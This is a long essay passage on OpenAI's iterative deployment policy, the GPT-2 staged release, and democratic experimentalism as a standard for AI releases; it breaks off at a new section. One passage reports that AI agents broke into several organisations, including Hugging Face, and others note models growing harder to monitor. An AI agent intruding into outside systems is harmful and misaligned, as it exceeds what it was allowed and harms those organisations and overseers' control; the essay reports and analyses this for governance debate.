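# Iterative AI deployment: democratic experiment or technocratic fait accompli?

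## What iterative deployment is and what developers claim for it

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing successively more capable AI systems and learning from the use of each before releasing the next. Its main advocate is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Supporters regard it as a safety measure, because developers can find a system's faults while the stakes are still low and the public can get used to AI gradually. Some critics call it an experiment on the public. Both camps accept that nobody knows beforehand exactly how a new system will affect its users and the people around them. They disagree about whether the public takes an active part in the experiment.

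The policy matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The best known are large language models. A developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Release is a separate step from training. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) reports that the company spent more than six months working on GPT-4 between the end of training and the public release.

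A developer releases a model by giving people outside the company a way to use it. It may put the model in its own product, such as ChatGPT, or offer it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model or switch it off. A developer may instead publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make the model work. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take the copies back.

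Staged release means widening access to one system in steps, for example from testers to selected customers to everyone. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of systems over time, so a company can open each new model to everyone on its first day and still call its policy iterative. Developers usually publish a system card with each release, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

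### From GPT-2 to "Our principles"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the trained model because people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI instead published a much smaller version and a technical paper. It described the decision as an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly again in six months.

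In May the company named its approach staged release and said the purpose was to give people time to assess the models, discuss what they meant for society and evaluate the effects after each stage. It published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two largest versions with outside partners. A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. The company planned to release the full model within a few months, but said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change that plan, without giving a numerical threshold for either.

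The full model came out that November. Readers in the Cornell study gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the previous size, and in *GPT-2 1.5B release* OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that it could not know of every threat. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's long report on the staged release, presented this approach as giving time to weigh risks and benefits between releasing one model size and the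 next.

After OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, it favored releasing models over holding them back. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and the company decided that the best way to a safe future was for many people to get used to the technology and expose its flaws quickly. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) gives the company's fullest statement of this reasoning. It argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. Releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which society had only "one shot to get it right". It would also give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation. OpenAI said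 it would change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* added a theory of how AI progresses. The company wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On the old view, researchers could only practise for that moment by treating current systems with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. On the new view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so deployment helps safety.

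In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credited it with leading to iterative deployment, which he ranked among the most important things the company had figured out (Altman, 2026).

### The dispute over GPT-2

Miles Brundage, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later headed policy research at OpenAI, objected publicly to the 2025 account, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He argued that the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. He also feared that the new account set up a burden of proof under which anyone who wants to hold back a model needs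 overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

The 2019 documents support him on motive. OpenAI's posts that February, August and November discussed fake news, spam, impersonation and bias, but never a leap to AGI. His description of the release needs a small correction. In February the company withheld the full model and promised only to discuss the matter again, and MIT Technology Review reported the staged release in May as a revision of that stance. Altman's 2026 text also quietly drops part of the 2025 account, which used GPT-2 as the example of the outlook that iterative deployment replaced. The 2026 text instead describes GPT-2 as the place where the company discovered iterative deployment.

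It is harder to say whether the worry was misplaced. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for present systems and still defends the caution of 2019. Nobody then knew what effects the full model would have. They turned out to be minor, but the point of a staged release was to find that out while it was still possible to stop. Jack Clark, another co-author of the GPT-2 announcement, draws a more sceptical lesson in a retrospective quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. He warns against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, although he still wants governments to monitor the effects of AI on society.

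The two readings of the GPT-2 episode imply opposite defaults. If it was an overreaction, developers should release a model unless someone can show that it is dangerous. If it was iterative deployment working properly, they should wait for evidence from each stage before starting the next.

### Restatements in autumn 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into several organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November, Altman called these incidents lessons in a learning process and again defended iterative deployment. He said the only known way to make the technology safe is to face reality, according to *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 relaying the New York Times.

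The break-ins are a poor example of iterative deployment. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that it failed to contain experimental systems, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. OpenAI disputes the allegations. But if the systems were experimental, they affected outsiders without being released, and the company learned from an accident rather than from a planned step. Altman said at the summit that it would be "very bad" if the world and the companies treated the next four years as they had the last four.

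On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, should become relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The company suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a common yardstick alongside other evaluations. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

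In 2025 the company argued that releasing one system teaches developers how to make the next one safe. The November proposal would change this by requiring the developer to show that specific safeguards work before going on. Experience with the last system would not be enough.

### The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI has never set out its case as a formal argument, but its statements since 2023 amount to four premises:

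1. Developers cannot foresee in the laboratory all the important effects of an AI system.
2. AI progress is continuous, so the lessons of one system carry over to the next.
3. Small steps limit the harm that any one release can do and give society time to adapt.
4. The alternative is development in secret, followed by a sudden jump.

From these it follows, on OpenAI's view, that developers should release successive systems with safeguards in place and learn from their use.

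OpenAI wrote in 2023 that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and hardly anyone denies this. But the argument for iterative deployment needs a stronger empirical claim, that general release reveals important things that controlled testing with outsiders cannot. A record showing that testers had already found most of the serious harms, or could easily have found them, would refute this claim. GPT-2 offers a little evidence of that kind. Research partners produced the most worrying findings, on persuasive fake news and extremist propaganda, and public use added no strong evidence of misuse. Still, GPT-2 was a research model of limited use to most people, and a research team would struggle to imitate the variety of things millions of people do with a chatbot.

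An opinion piece in The Hill illustrates the point with an imaginary drug company that sells an unsafe drug and promises to learn as it goes. Real drug companies must test their products in controlled settings and make a case for safety and effectiveness before general sale. The analogy is imperfect, since a language model has no single intended use to test it against. But it does show that not knowing a product's effects can be as much a reason for careful trials as for general release.

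Continuity is also an empirical premise. It requires safeguards that work on one system to work on its successor too, not just a smooth rise in capability. A safeguard that held for one model and abruptly failed for the next would count against the premise, and a pattern of such failures would refute it. Mowshowitz thinks there have already been several jumps, and lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible cases. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would be like that.

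OpenAI's own statements show that it expects at least some lessons from earlier models to stop applying. In 2025 it described insights from those models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones. A year later Altman said that the emergent behaviour of AI systems, meaning abilities and habits that nobody designed, would become increasingly difficult to predict. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company acknowledged that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. These statements do not prove a sudden break.

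The premise about small steps is partly empirical. It would fail if developers released new systems faster than schools, courts and regulators could adjust to the last one, or if the releases sped up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT sped up the field by setting off a surge of use, interest and spending. Researchers could test the premise by comparing the interval between releases with the time institutions take to respond.

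Measurement cannot settle the rest of the premise, because how much harm is acceptable, and to whom, is a value judgment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports Altman's view that the benefits justify some harm. Someone could agree with him on every fact and still reject that trade-off. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, came close to making this point at an OpenAI Forum event in February 2026, when he argued that safety needs democratic input to define acceptable risk.

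### Is secrecy the alternative?

Altman's stock reply to critics of release is that holding back would be worse. An unofficial summary of one of his interviews, *Iterative Deployment*, gives the gist as "AI and surprise don't go together": if a company works in secret until it reaches a major milestone, the world has no chance to prepare. This is a strong argument against building ever stronger systems and showing them to nobody, but a much weaker one against the several options between secrecy and general release. OpenAI took one of these in 2019, when it lent unreleased versions of GPT-2 to outside researchers. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI listed more for systems whose risks become unacceptable, including access for trusted users only, deployment in constrained environments, and releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. A developer could also avoid surprising the world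 by publishing what a system can do without letting anyone use it.

Other developers justify their releases differently. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, argued in its March 2023 statement of core views on AI safety that researchers must work on the most capable models to make them safe. It also disclosed that it had trained a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Under its 2024 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests its models for capabilities that could cause severe harm and plans extra safeguards for models that approach set thresholds. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 for publishing model weights on the grounds that many outsiders can then examine a model and no single company controls the technology. Of the four companies, OpenAI goes furthest in treating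 the public's gradual exposure to AI as a safety benefit in its own right. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that this outlook fits the company's commercial strategy well. This does not refute OpenAI's argument, but it is a reason for people with no stake in the releases to test its premises.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the opposite approach when he left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, which announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. Such a firm exposes nobody to half-tested products and does not have to rush them to market. But it misses whatever can be learned only from real use, and outsiders must trust its own judgement of when the system is safe. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said he had come to put more weight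 on deploying AI gradually.

Gradual release probably leaves the public better informed than secrecy would, but that is a low standard, and a policy can meet it without being democratic.

### Learning, adapting and deciding

Altman makes three claims in "Our principles" that defenders of iterative deployment often treat as one. The first is that developers learn from real use how their systems behave and how people misuse them. The second is that society adapts to each level of capability before the next arrives. The third is that people should settle the key questions about AI through democratic processes, rather than leave them to AI laboratories alone.

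Developers can learn and society can adapt without society deciding anything. A company might release a new model every six months, study how people use it and improve its safeguards, while schools rewrite their exams, employers retrain their staff and banks learn to recognise new kinds of fraud. All this can happen without anyone outside the company having a say in whether, when or on what terms the next model appears. Society can also decide without a release, since a legislature could forbid a system, or permit it under conditions, before anyone had used it.

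The best argument for a connection is that experience makes people better judges. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in its development, and that firsthand experience with the company's tools had helped bring various groups into the conversation. A teacher who has spent a year with students using chatbots knows things about a proposed rule on chatbots in schools that she could not have learned from a forecast. But she also needs a procedure that can give her judgement binding force, and a conversation with the company does not provide one.

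Altman writes that democratic control must come in addition to giving everyone access to AI, but he doesn't explain how that control would work. He expects OpenAI to make mistakes, welcomes scrutiny, and promises that it will "learn quickly and course-correct", which leaves the correcting to the company.

OpenAI has voiced similar commitments for years. In 2023 it called for public consultation on major decisions and for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw it from use. In June 2026 *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could help the world to slow frontier development when necessary. Apart from some programmes for public input, though, the company describes these arrangements as things that others have yet to build. Some of its advice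 to governments also points towards fewer public decisions in the meantime. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) argued that most uses of AI at about the current level should face minimal additional regulation, and that developers should not have to deal with fifty different sets of state rules. An elected national legislature could reasonably agree, but until one takes up the question, developers decide what to release.

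When Altman announced the November 2026 proposal, he wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. In the accompanying essay, he and Brockman asked the other leading developers to commit to never giving up human control in order to build superintelligence.

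## What makes an experiment on society democratic

Altman says that society will have to decide how capable AI should become, but he leaves open who belongs to that society and how it would reach a decision. The American philosopher John Dewey (1927) offered an answer to both questions in *The Public and Its Problems*. He was a pragmatist, meaning that he judged a belief by what follows from acting on it, and he thought people should judge policies the same way. Democratic experimentalism, which grew out of his work, is the view that public rules are provisional and that the people they affect should help to test and revise them.

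### Who the public is

Dewey begins with the fact that dealings between people often affect others. A conversation is private if it affects only the people having it, but it becomes a public matter if two merchants use it to plan a monopoly, because that affects many people who were not there. A public, in Dewey's sense, is everyone affected so seriously by the indirect consequences of others' dealings that someone needs to look after those consequences systematically. His example is the blood feud. An injury was once the business of the attacker and the victim alone, but then friends and relatives joined in, and the quarrel could last for generations and ruin whole families. The people it harmed indirectly became a public and set up ways of settling such disputes.

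People therefore belong to a public if a transaction affects them, even if they have not bought or used anything. When a student subscribes to a chatbot, the teacher who can no longer tell who wrote the student's essay belongs to the public that the transaction creates, though she took no part in it. Dewey thought that whether a transaction with side effects needs public control varies with time and place, and that people can find out only by studying the consequences. A research model with a few hundred users may create no public, while a chatbot with millions of users almost certainly does.

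A public also needs some means of acting. Its members take no direct part in the dealings that affect them, so they need officials to represent their interests. Dewey thought that new industries and inventions regularly upset this arrangement by changing who is affected by whose actions. The new public then stays unorganised for a long time, because the political institutions it inherits were built for an earlier public and obstruct it. If he was right, the lack of any public decision about an AI system does not show that people have accepted it, since they may have no body through which to accept or refuse it.

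### Policies as working hypotheses

Dewey's account of how a public should decide rests on his account of how people learn. Simon (2011), in *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy*, explains that the pragmatists saw people as living by habits and rules that store past experience. Sometimes a new experience does not fit the rule, as when someone who has always liked pork chops is served one she dislikes, or a soldier who has never questioned his orders receives one that would harm civilians. The pragmatists called the resulting unease an "irritation", and it prompts people to reconsider the rule. Ralston (2012), in *Dewey and Hayek on Democratic Experimentalism*, describes the sequence as a felt difficulty that leads to doubt, then investigation, and finally a remedy.

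Dewey's model for doing this together was science. Simon writes that, in Dewey's view of science, anyone may challenge an accepted belief. Those who disagree then settle on a procedure for testing the rival claims, usually by varying one thing while keeping the rest comparable. They measure the results by agreed criteria and work out what the results mean for the belief. The participants reach a conclusion by informal consensus, not by order or majority vote.

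In this sequence, people agree on the criteria before the results come in. Whoever picks the criteria has a large influence on the verdict, and OpenAI made that choice alone during the staged release of GPT-2.

In *The Problem of Method*, the last chapter of his book, Dewey applies this way of thinking to politics. He writes that policies should be treated as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to". People must constantly observe a policy's consequences, with proper means of doing so, and be ready to revise it in light of what they find. He adds that he is describing a way of thinking more than proposing laboratory-style trials.

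Altman's promise that OpenAI will correct its mistakes fits this part of Dewey's view well. But Dewey would have objected to leaving the observing and correcting to the company, for reasons that come from his dispute with the defenders of expert rule.

### Experts and the man who wears the shoe

Dewey wrote *The Public and Its Problems* largely in reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann, according to Standard Ebooks' page on the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* counts Lippmann among the sceptics about participatory democracy. In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), Lippmann argued that modern society is too large and complicated for ordinary citizens to direct, and that people act on simplified, easily manipulated pictures of events they have never witnessed. He thought officials should govern with the help of trained specialists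 who gather the facts, while the public should only back or replace the officials, mainly when something has gone wrong. This is a serious argument for leaving AI releases to specialists, since few voters could check the tests in a system card and their opinions might well follow the latest headline.

Dewey agreed with much of this diagnosis, but in *The Problem of Method* he gives several arguments against rule by experts. If the masses are as ignorant and fickle as the critics say, he writes, they are even less fit to submit quietly to rule by intellectuals. Experts could hold power only by becoming the tools of big business or by allying themselves with the masses, which would mean sharing power. Experts who form a separate class also lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches", Dewey writes, even if the shoemaker is the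 better judge of how to fix it. And nobody can yet tell how well ordinary people would judge, because secrecy and propaganda deprive them of the facts.

From this he derives a division of labour. Experts investigate and publish their findings, but their expertise does not extend to framing policy. Citizens need only be able to judge what the findings mean for their common concerns, not to do the research themselves.

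The most sensible reading of the shoemaker example is that he chooses how to mend the shoe after the wearer has told him what is wrong with it and what he needs it for. The example therefore fits this division, even though the shoemaker chooses the remedy as well as finding the facts. The same applies to AI. Engineers can measure how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and how often it refuses a harmless question, and they know best how to change either rate. But patients, nurses and everyone else who lives with the result should decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one dangerous answer. When technical experts decide that too, without answering to the people it affects, the arrangement is a technocracy.

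Facts and values are harder to separate than this example suggests. Simon points out that Dewey denied a sharp division between them. People's views on the death penalty, for example, depend partly on whether it deters crime. A public that helps to frame policy must therefore be willing to change its mind in response to evidence. But experts also make value judgments when they choose which effects to measure, so citizens have a reason to take part before measurement begins.

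### Turning the method into institutions

Dewey said little about the institutions his democracy would need. Michael Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, tried to supply them for the United States. They began by arguing that national affairs had become too varied and changeable for Congress or its agencies to write rules that settled most cases in advance, and that broadly worded laws let interest groups push the interpretations that suited them.

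Dorf and Sabel's remedy was to give states, cities and other local bodies wide freedom to set goals and choose how to reach them, on condition that they shared what they learned. Regional and national bodies would collect this information, and federal agencies would use it to set performance standards based on the best existing practice. The firms and local bodies that supplied the information would gain the freedom to try their own solutions. Courts would check whether the agencies were gathering and spreading the lessons, so judges would no longer have to guess what an ideal agency would have done. Dorf and Sabel saw this kind of government already emerging in areas as different as nuclear safety, community policing and child protection.

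OpenAI has complained about fifty different sets of state rules, which are mainly a cost to a company. Under the proposal, an experimentalist would treat them as fifty trials of how to govern the same technology, in which one state can learn from another's mistakes. Dorf and Sabel would still want a national body to collect and compare the results, because without one the states would learn little from each other.

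Nineteen years later, Sabel and Simon's *Democratic Experimentalism* (2017) gave the scheme a more general form. It presents the scheme as a response to uncertainty, defined as the inability to anticipate future states of the world, let alone assign probabilities to them. The scheme has a centre and local units, such as a national government and its states, or a regulator and the private firms it oversees. Together with outside stakeholders, they agree on a broad goal such as "adequate education" and on provisional ways of measuring progress towards it. The units then pursue the goal as they see fit. In return, they report their results regularly, submit to comparison with units that tried something else, and explain any lack of progress. The participants use the comparison to revise the goals, measures and procedures, and the cycle repeats.

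Four working practices keep this cycle going. The first is the rolling rule, which staff follow unless doing so would defeat its purpose. Anyone who departs from the rule must say so, and others then review the departure. If the reviewers uphold it, they rewrite the rule. An ordinary bureaucracy would punish or ignore the departure and learn nothing from it.

Root-cause analysis examines unexpected events, such as a death in a hospital or a near miss between two aircraft. Investigators look past the immediate cause for a flaw in the system that allowed the event to happen. They assume that the plan itself may be wrong, even if everyone carried it out properly.

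In peer review, the person responsible for a particular case explains to colleagues what she did, and they question her and give their assessment. The practice is based on the idea that people who do the work know things their superiors do not, and should therefore help change the rules.

Performance measures track both whether people follow the rules and whether the rules achieve their purpose. They are meant to start a discussion, which may lead participants to change the goal. Participants may also have to replace a measure once people learn to satisfy it without doing any good, as when teachers teach to the test.

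None of these practices is democratic in itself. Sabel and Simon note that the best-known early models were Toyota's production system and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Neither puts its decisions to the people it affects. They also warn that managers can use the same practices to tighten control from above, or adopt them insincerely and produce only paperwork. An AI company could thus be a superb learning organisation, investigating every incident, reviewing every departure from its safety rules and publishing excellent statistics, without giving the public any part in its decisions. Sabel and Simon argue that such a regime is legitimate when it runs these practices responsibly and is also open to the citizens it affects.

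### A food-safety law as a model

Private firms can take part in such an arrangement, and food safety is Sabel and Simon's clearest case. American companies first developed Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, and the Food Safety Modernization Act later required a comprehensive system of the same type. Each firm draws up its own plan for reaching the public goals within uniform limits, rather than following one detailed rule book written for every factory, and measures its performance by indicators that the regulator sets.

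Suppose a dairy makes soft cheese and identifies bacterial growth in storage as its main danger. Its plan might set a temperature for the cold store and a schedule for checking it. The regulator verifies that the plan and the monitoring are adequate. One night the cooling fails, but a worker notices before any cheese leaves the building. Although nobody has fallen ill, the dairy must report the near miss and consider how to prevent another, and the regulator reviews its response. If a second dairy has an alarm that catches such failures earlier, the regulator may make alarms compulsory. The first dairy can still use a different method if it shows that the method works equally well.

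In this example the dairy designs and runs the trial and collects most of the data, without officials designing its products. But it does not set the goal, it must report near misses, and it does not make the final decision on whether its response was good enough. Under iterative deployment as OpenAI describes it, the developer runs the experiment and also sets the goal, decides whether to disclose near misses, and makes the final judgment on its own response.

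Consumers do not take part in decisions in this account. The regulator acts for them, as Dewey's officials act for a public, so the arrangement depends on the regulator's independence. Sabel and Simon themselves list the capture of regulators by established firms among the reasons an older style of American regulation collapsed. Comparing firms would also be harder in AI than in food, because a food regulator can compare many dairies that face a familiar danger, while only a few companies build frontier models and some of the dangers are new.

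### Sixteen conditions for experimenting with technology

Dewey and the legal scholars wrote about policies and public services. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, applies the idea of experiment to technology. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Google's smart glasses, Google Glass, met this definition, but a new bridge of a known design does not. Introducing an experimental technology is a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, because its effects become known only as society uses it.

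To determine when such an experiment is acceptable, van de Poel went through three sets of rules for research on human beings: the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the United States' Common Rule. He sorted their requirements under four principles of medical ethics and adapted them to technology, which produced a list of sixteen conditions.

| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 1. No other reasonable way of learning about the risks and benefits remains. 2. Someone monitors data and risks while respecting privacy. 3. Those in charge are able and willing to adapt or stop the experiment. 4. They contain risks as far as is reasonably possible. 5. They scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. They keep the set-up flexible and avoid lock-in, the state in which leaving a technology has become very costly. 7. They avoid experiments that undermine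 resilience. |
| Doing good | 8. It is reasonable to expect social benefits. 9. Everyone knows who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, adapting and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. The experiment's subjects receive information about it. 11. Democratically legitimised bodies approve it. 12. Subjects can influence its setting up, running, monitoring, evaluation, adaptation and stopping. 13. Subjects can withdraw. |
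| Justice | 14. Vulnerable people stay out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from it. 15. The distribution of hazards and benefits is fair. 16. Harm is reversible or, if it cannot be, the victims receive compensation. |

A careful developer could largely meet the conditions on harm by itself. Scaling up in deliberate steps and watching for trouble is close to how OpenAI describes its policy. The demand that other ways of learning be exhausted first is stricter than OpenAI's position, because it requires the developer to have reached the limits of laboratory tests, not just to show that such limits exist.

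Van de Poel replaces each person's informed consent with approval by a democratically legitimised body, partly because individual consent would let anyone affected veto an experiment, however great its benefits to society. Developers cannot provide this approval themselves, because a company's board or safety committee lacks democratic legitimacy even if its members are wise and careful. An elected legislature has it, and an agency acting on a legislature's instructions arguably does too, though van de Poel does not say which bodies would qualify.

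With collective approval, a majority may agree to an experiment whose burdens fall on a minority. Van de Poel therefore adds that subjects must be able to influence the experiment at every stage and to leave it. He means much more than customer feedback. A user who reports a bad answer may affect how the developer adjusts a model, but has no effect on whether the experiment begins or ends.

He bases the right to withdraw on medicine, where a patient can leave a trial, but it applies only partly to experiments on society. The student can cancel a chatbot subscription, but the teacher cannot withdraw from her pupils' use of chatbots without leaving her job. People like her have to rely mainly on approval and influence.

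Each of Van de Poel's sixteen conditions holds unless there is a stronger moral reason against it, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience with it. A release that fails one condition may still be acceptable, but somebody must then give a moral reason that outweighs the failure.

### Learning by living under a rule

One objection to requiring approval in advance is that people may be unable to judge a change until they have lived with it. Michael Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments* makes the best philosophical case for this view, and with it the best democratic case for sometimes acting before people agree.

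He begins with cases in which moral approval followed reform. The US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954 despite massive opposition, which faded only over many years. Support for same-sex marriage became broad in the United States only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. In both cases the reformers had argued their position and failed to persuade a large part of the population.

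Fuerstein explains this by arguing that people make moral judgments of others partly through emotional responses, which depend on whom they meet and on what terms. He cites psychological research finding that friendships between groups tend to reduce prejudice. Under segregation, white Americans rarely met Black Americans as equals, so segregation itself had shaped their moral judgment of it. More discussion or imagination would have started from the same distorted picture. The reform changed these relationships, which gave people grounds for a better judgment.

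Developers could cite this argument to support their claim that people judge AI better once they have used it. But Fuerstein requires that a democratic experiment take place where citizens share political power fairly, enjoy the usual civil liberties and can take a meaningful part in many areas of public life. It begins with a group's grievance against existing arrangements, and the group builds support for a remedy, whereas a model release usually begins with a company's product.

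Fuerstein also faces the objection that people will come to approve of whatever they have to live with, good or bad. If segregation had grown worse, citizens might have come to see it as even more just. He replies that democracies tend to unsettle bad changes, because some of the people who suffer will recognise the injustice, explain it to others and gather enough power to undo it. This reply works only if these people can still reverse the change, and he expects the process to take a long time, often several generations. AI developers, by contrast, release new models within months of each other. Familiarity with a chatbot after a year may be the learning Fuerstein describes or the habituation that worries his critics, and we could not tell which from a survey of satisfied users.

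His argument does show that a democratic experiment doesn't have to wait for consensus. Even the Supreme Court, which is not a majoritarian body, can start one. But the court was part of a constitutional system that let citizens respond through speech, protest and votes.

### The five-question test

Dewey, the legal experimentalists, van de Poel and Fuerstein disagree about much, but together they supply five questions to ask about any release.

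1. Who frames the experiment? If the wearer knows where the shoe pinches, the people affected need a part in saying what a release is for and what would count as failure. In Sabel and Simon's scheme, the centre, the local units and outside stakeholders settle goals and measures together.
2. Who is exposed, and on what terms? A public includes people who never agreed to anything. Van de Poel's conditions cover what subjects know, whether they can leave, and whether the hazards and benefits are fairly shared.
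3. Who sees the results? Citizens cannot judge the bearing of facts that nobody gives them. The dairy's duty to report a near miss exists because a firm has reasons to keep quiet.
4. Who can revise? Revision means changing, restricting or withdrawing the system, or the policy behind it. Someone who answers to the public must be able to require a change, since a right to suggest one leaves the decision where it was.
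5. Can it be undone? Fuerstein's defence of acting before agreement fails if the losers cannot reverse the result. The danger grows with time, because of what van de Poel, following David Collingridge, calls the control dilemma: by the time society understands a technology's effects, the technology has often become hard to change.

The answers are matters of degree, and a good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A developer that publishes every test result but keeps the sole power to act on them informs the public without giving it any say in the decisions. The same questions apply to governments, and a state laboratory that secretly released a system for purposes it alone had chosen would do worse on them than many companies.

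The test does not require unanimity, which would give every affected person the veto that van de Poel rejects, or a referendum on each release. Dewey expected publics to act through officials, and a legislature could set the terms for a whole class of systems and appoint a body to review each one, much as a food regulator reviews plans without a public vote on each product. Citizens do not need to understand how a model works, just as the man with the sore foot does not need to know how to make a shoe. A release can begin without the public's approval if a body that answers to the public set the terms beforehand and can stop the release afterwards.

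Under Dewey's definition of a public, this standard demands more of a product the more it affects third parties. That answers the possible objection that hardly any product meets the standard. Companies sell new cameras and kitchen appliances without asking the public what the experiment is for, and few people call that undemocratic, but these products mostly affect the people who buy them. How much a given AI system affects third parties is partly a factual question, and those who release it are not the best people to settle it alone.

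### Does the standard assume equal power?

Experimentalists often describe people reasoning together about a shared problem. Sabel and Simon compare Dewey's idea of society to a lifeboat, in which people of different backgrounds cooperate because their welfare depends on it. In AI, the participants have very unequal resources. A developer has the model, the usage data, engineers and lawyers, while a teachers' union or a patients' group has little besides its members' experience. Ralston argues that Dorf and Sabel underestimate the threat of strategic action, in which participants use a joint process to pursue their own advantage. Ralston acknowledges that they offer some protection, because local bodies must state their reasons for changing a rule, and agencies and courts can step in when a change violates norms of fairness. But a participant with enough staff can usually produce good reasons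 for a change it already wanted.

Sabel and Simon concede the critics' factual claims that the outcome of a collaborative process depends on the participants' resources, and that even a disadvantaged group's consent may reflect its disadvantage. They offer three replies. A neutral moderator can make sure everyone is heard, and weaker participants can receive money for research and for arguing their case. The law can change what happens if the participants fail to agree. It can also rule out some outcomes from the start, such as racial discrimination or taking the property of someone who had no part in the process.

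Changing the default is the most powerful of these. Their example is the US Endangered Species Act. Before the Act, a builder could destroy a rare animal's habitat without asking anyone. Under the Act, the project may go ahead only if the responsible official commits to an adequate plan for limiting the harm, and one key test of adequacy is whether the stakeholders approve. Lawyers call this a penalty default, a deliberately harsh rule meant to make the stronger side negotiate. The builder now needs the conservationists' cooperation, even though they are no richer than before.

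This doesn't remove the difficulty, since a legislature has to write the default, and wealthy companies have influence there too. Sabel and Simon admit that some anxiety about equality will remain after every safeguard, because people can rarely predict how inequality will affect a result, and so can rarely tell afterwards how much it did.

The democratic standard can survive this admission because it does not require equal power. Fuerstein asks that at least some of those who suffer most from an injustice can recognise it, say so, recruit others and reopen the question, not that every citizen be equally well placed to spot it. But a developer that needs nobody's agreement before a release does not have to meet even this standard, because it can consult widely and lose nothing by ignoring the answers.

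## Who decides what a release is meant to test

The dairy in the food-safety example designs its own safety plan, but the law sets the goal. An AI developer normally chooses both. Most of the people a release will affect hear about it only after the developer has decided what the release is for and what would count as failure.

### How a company frames a release

A developer's executives decide which model to train, which product to put it in and when to launch. Their board, investors and large customers can influence them, but teachers, translators and others affected by the release have no regular way to do so before the launch.

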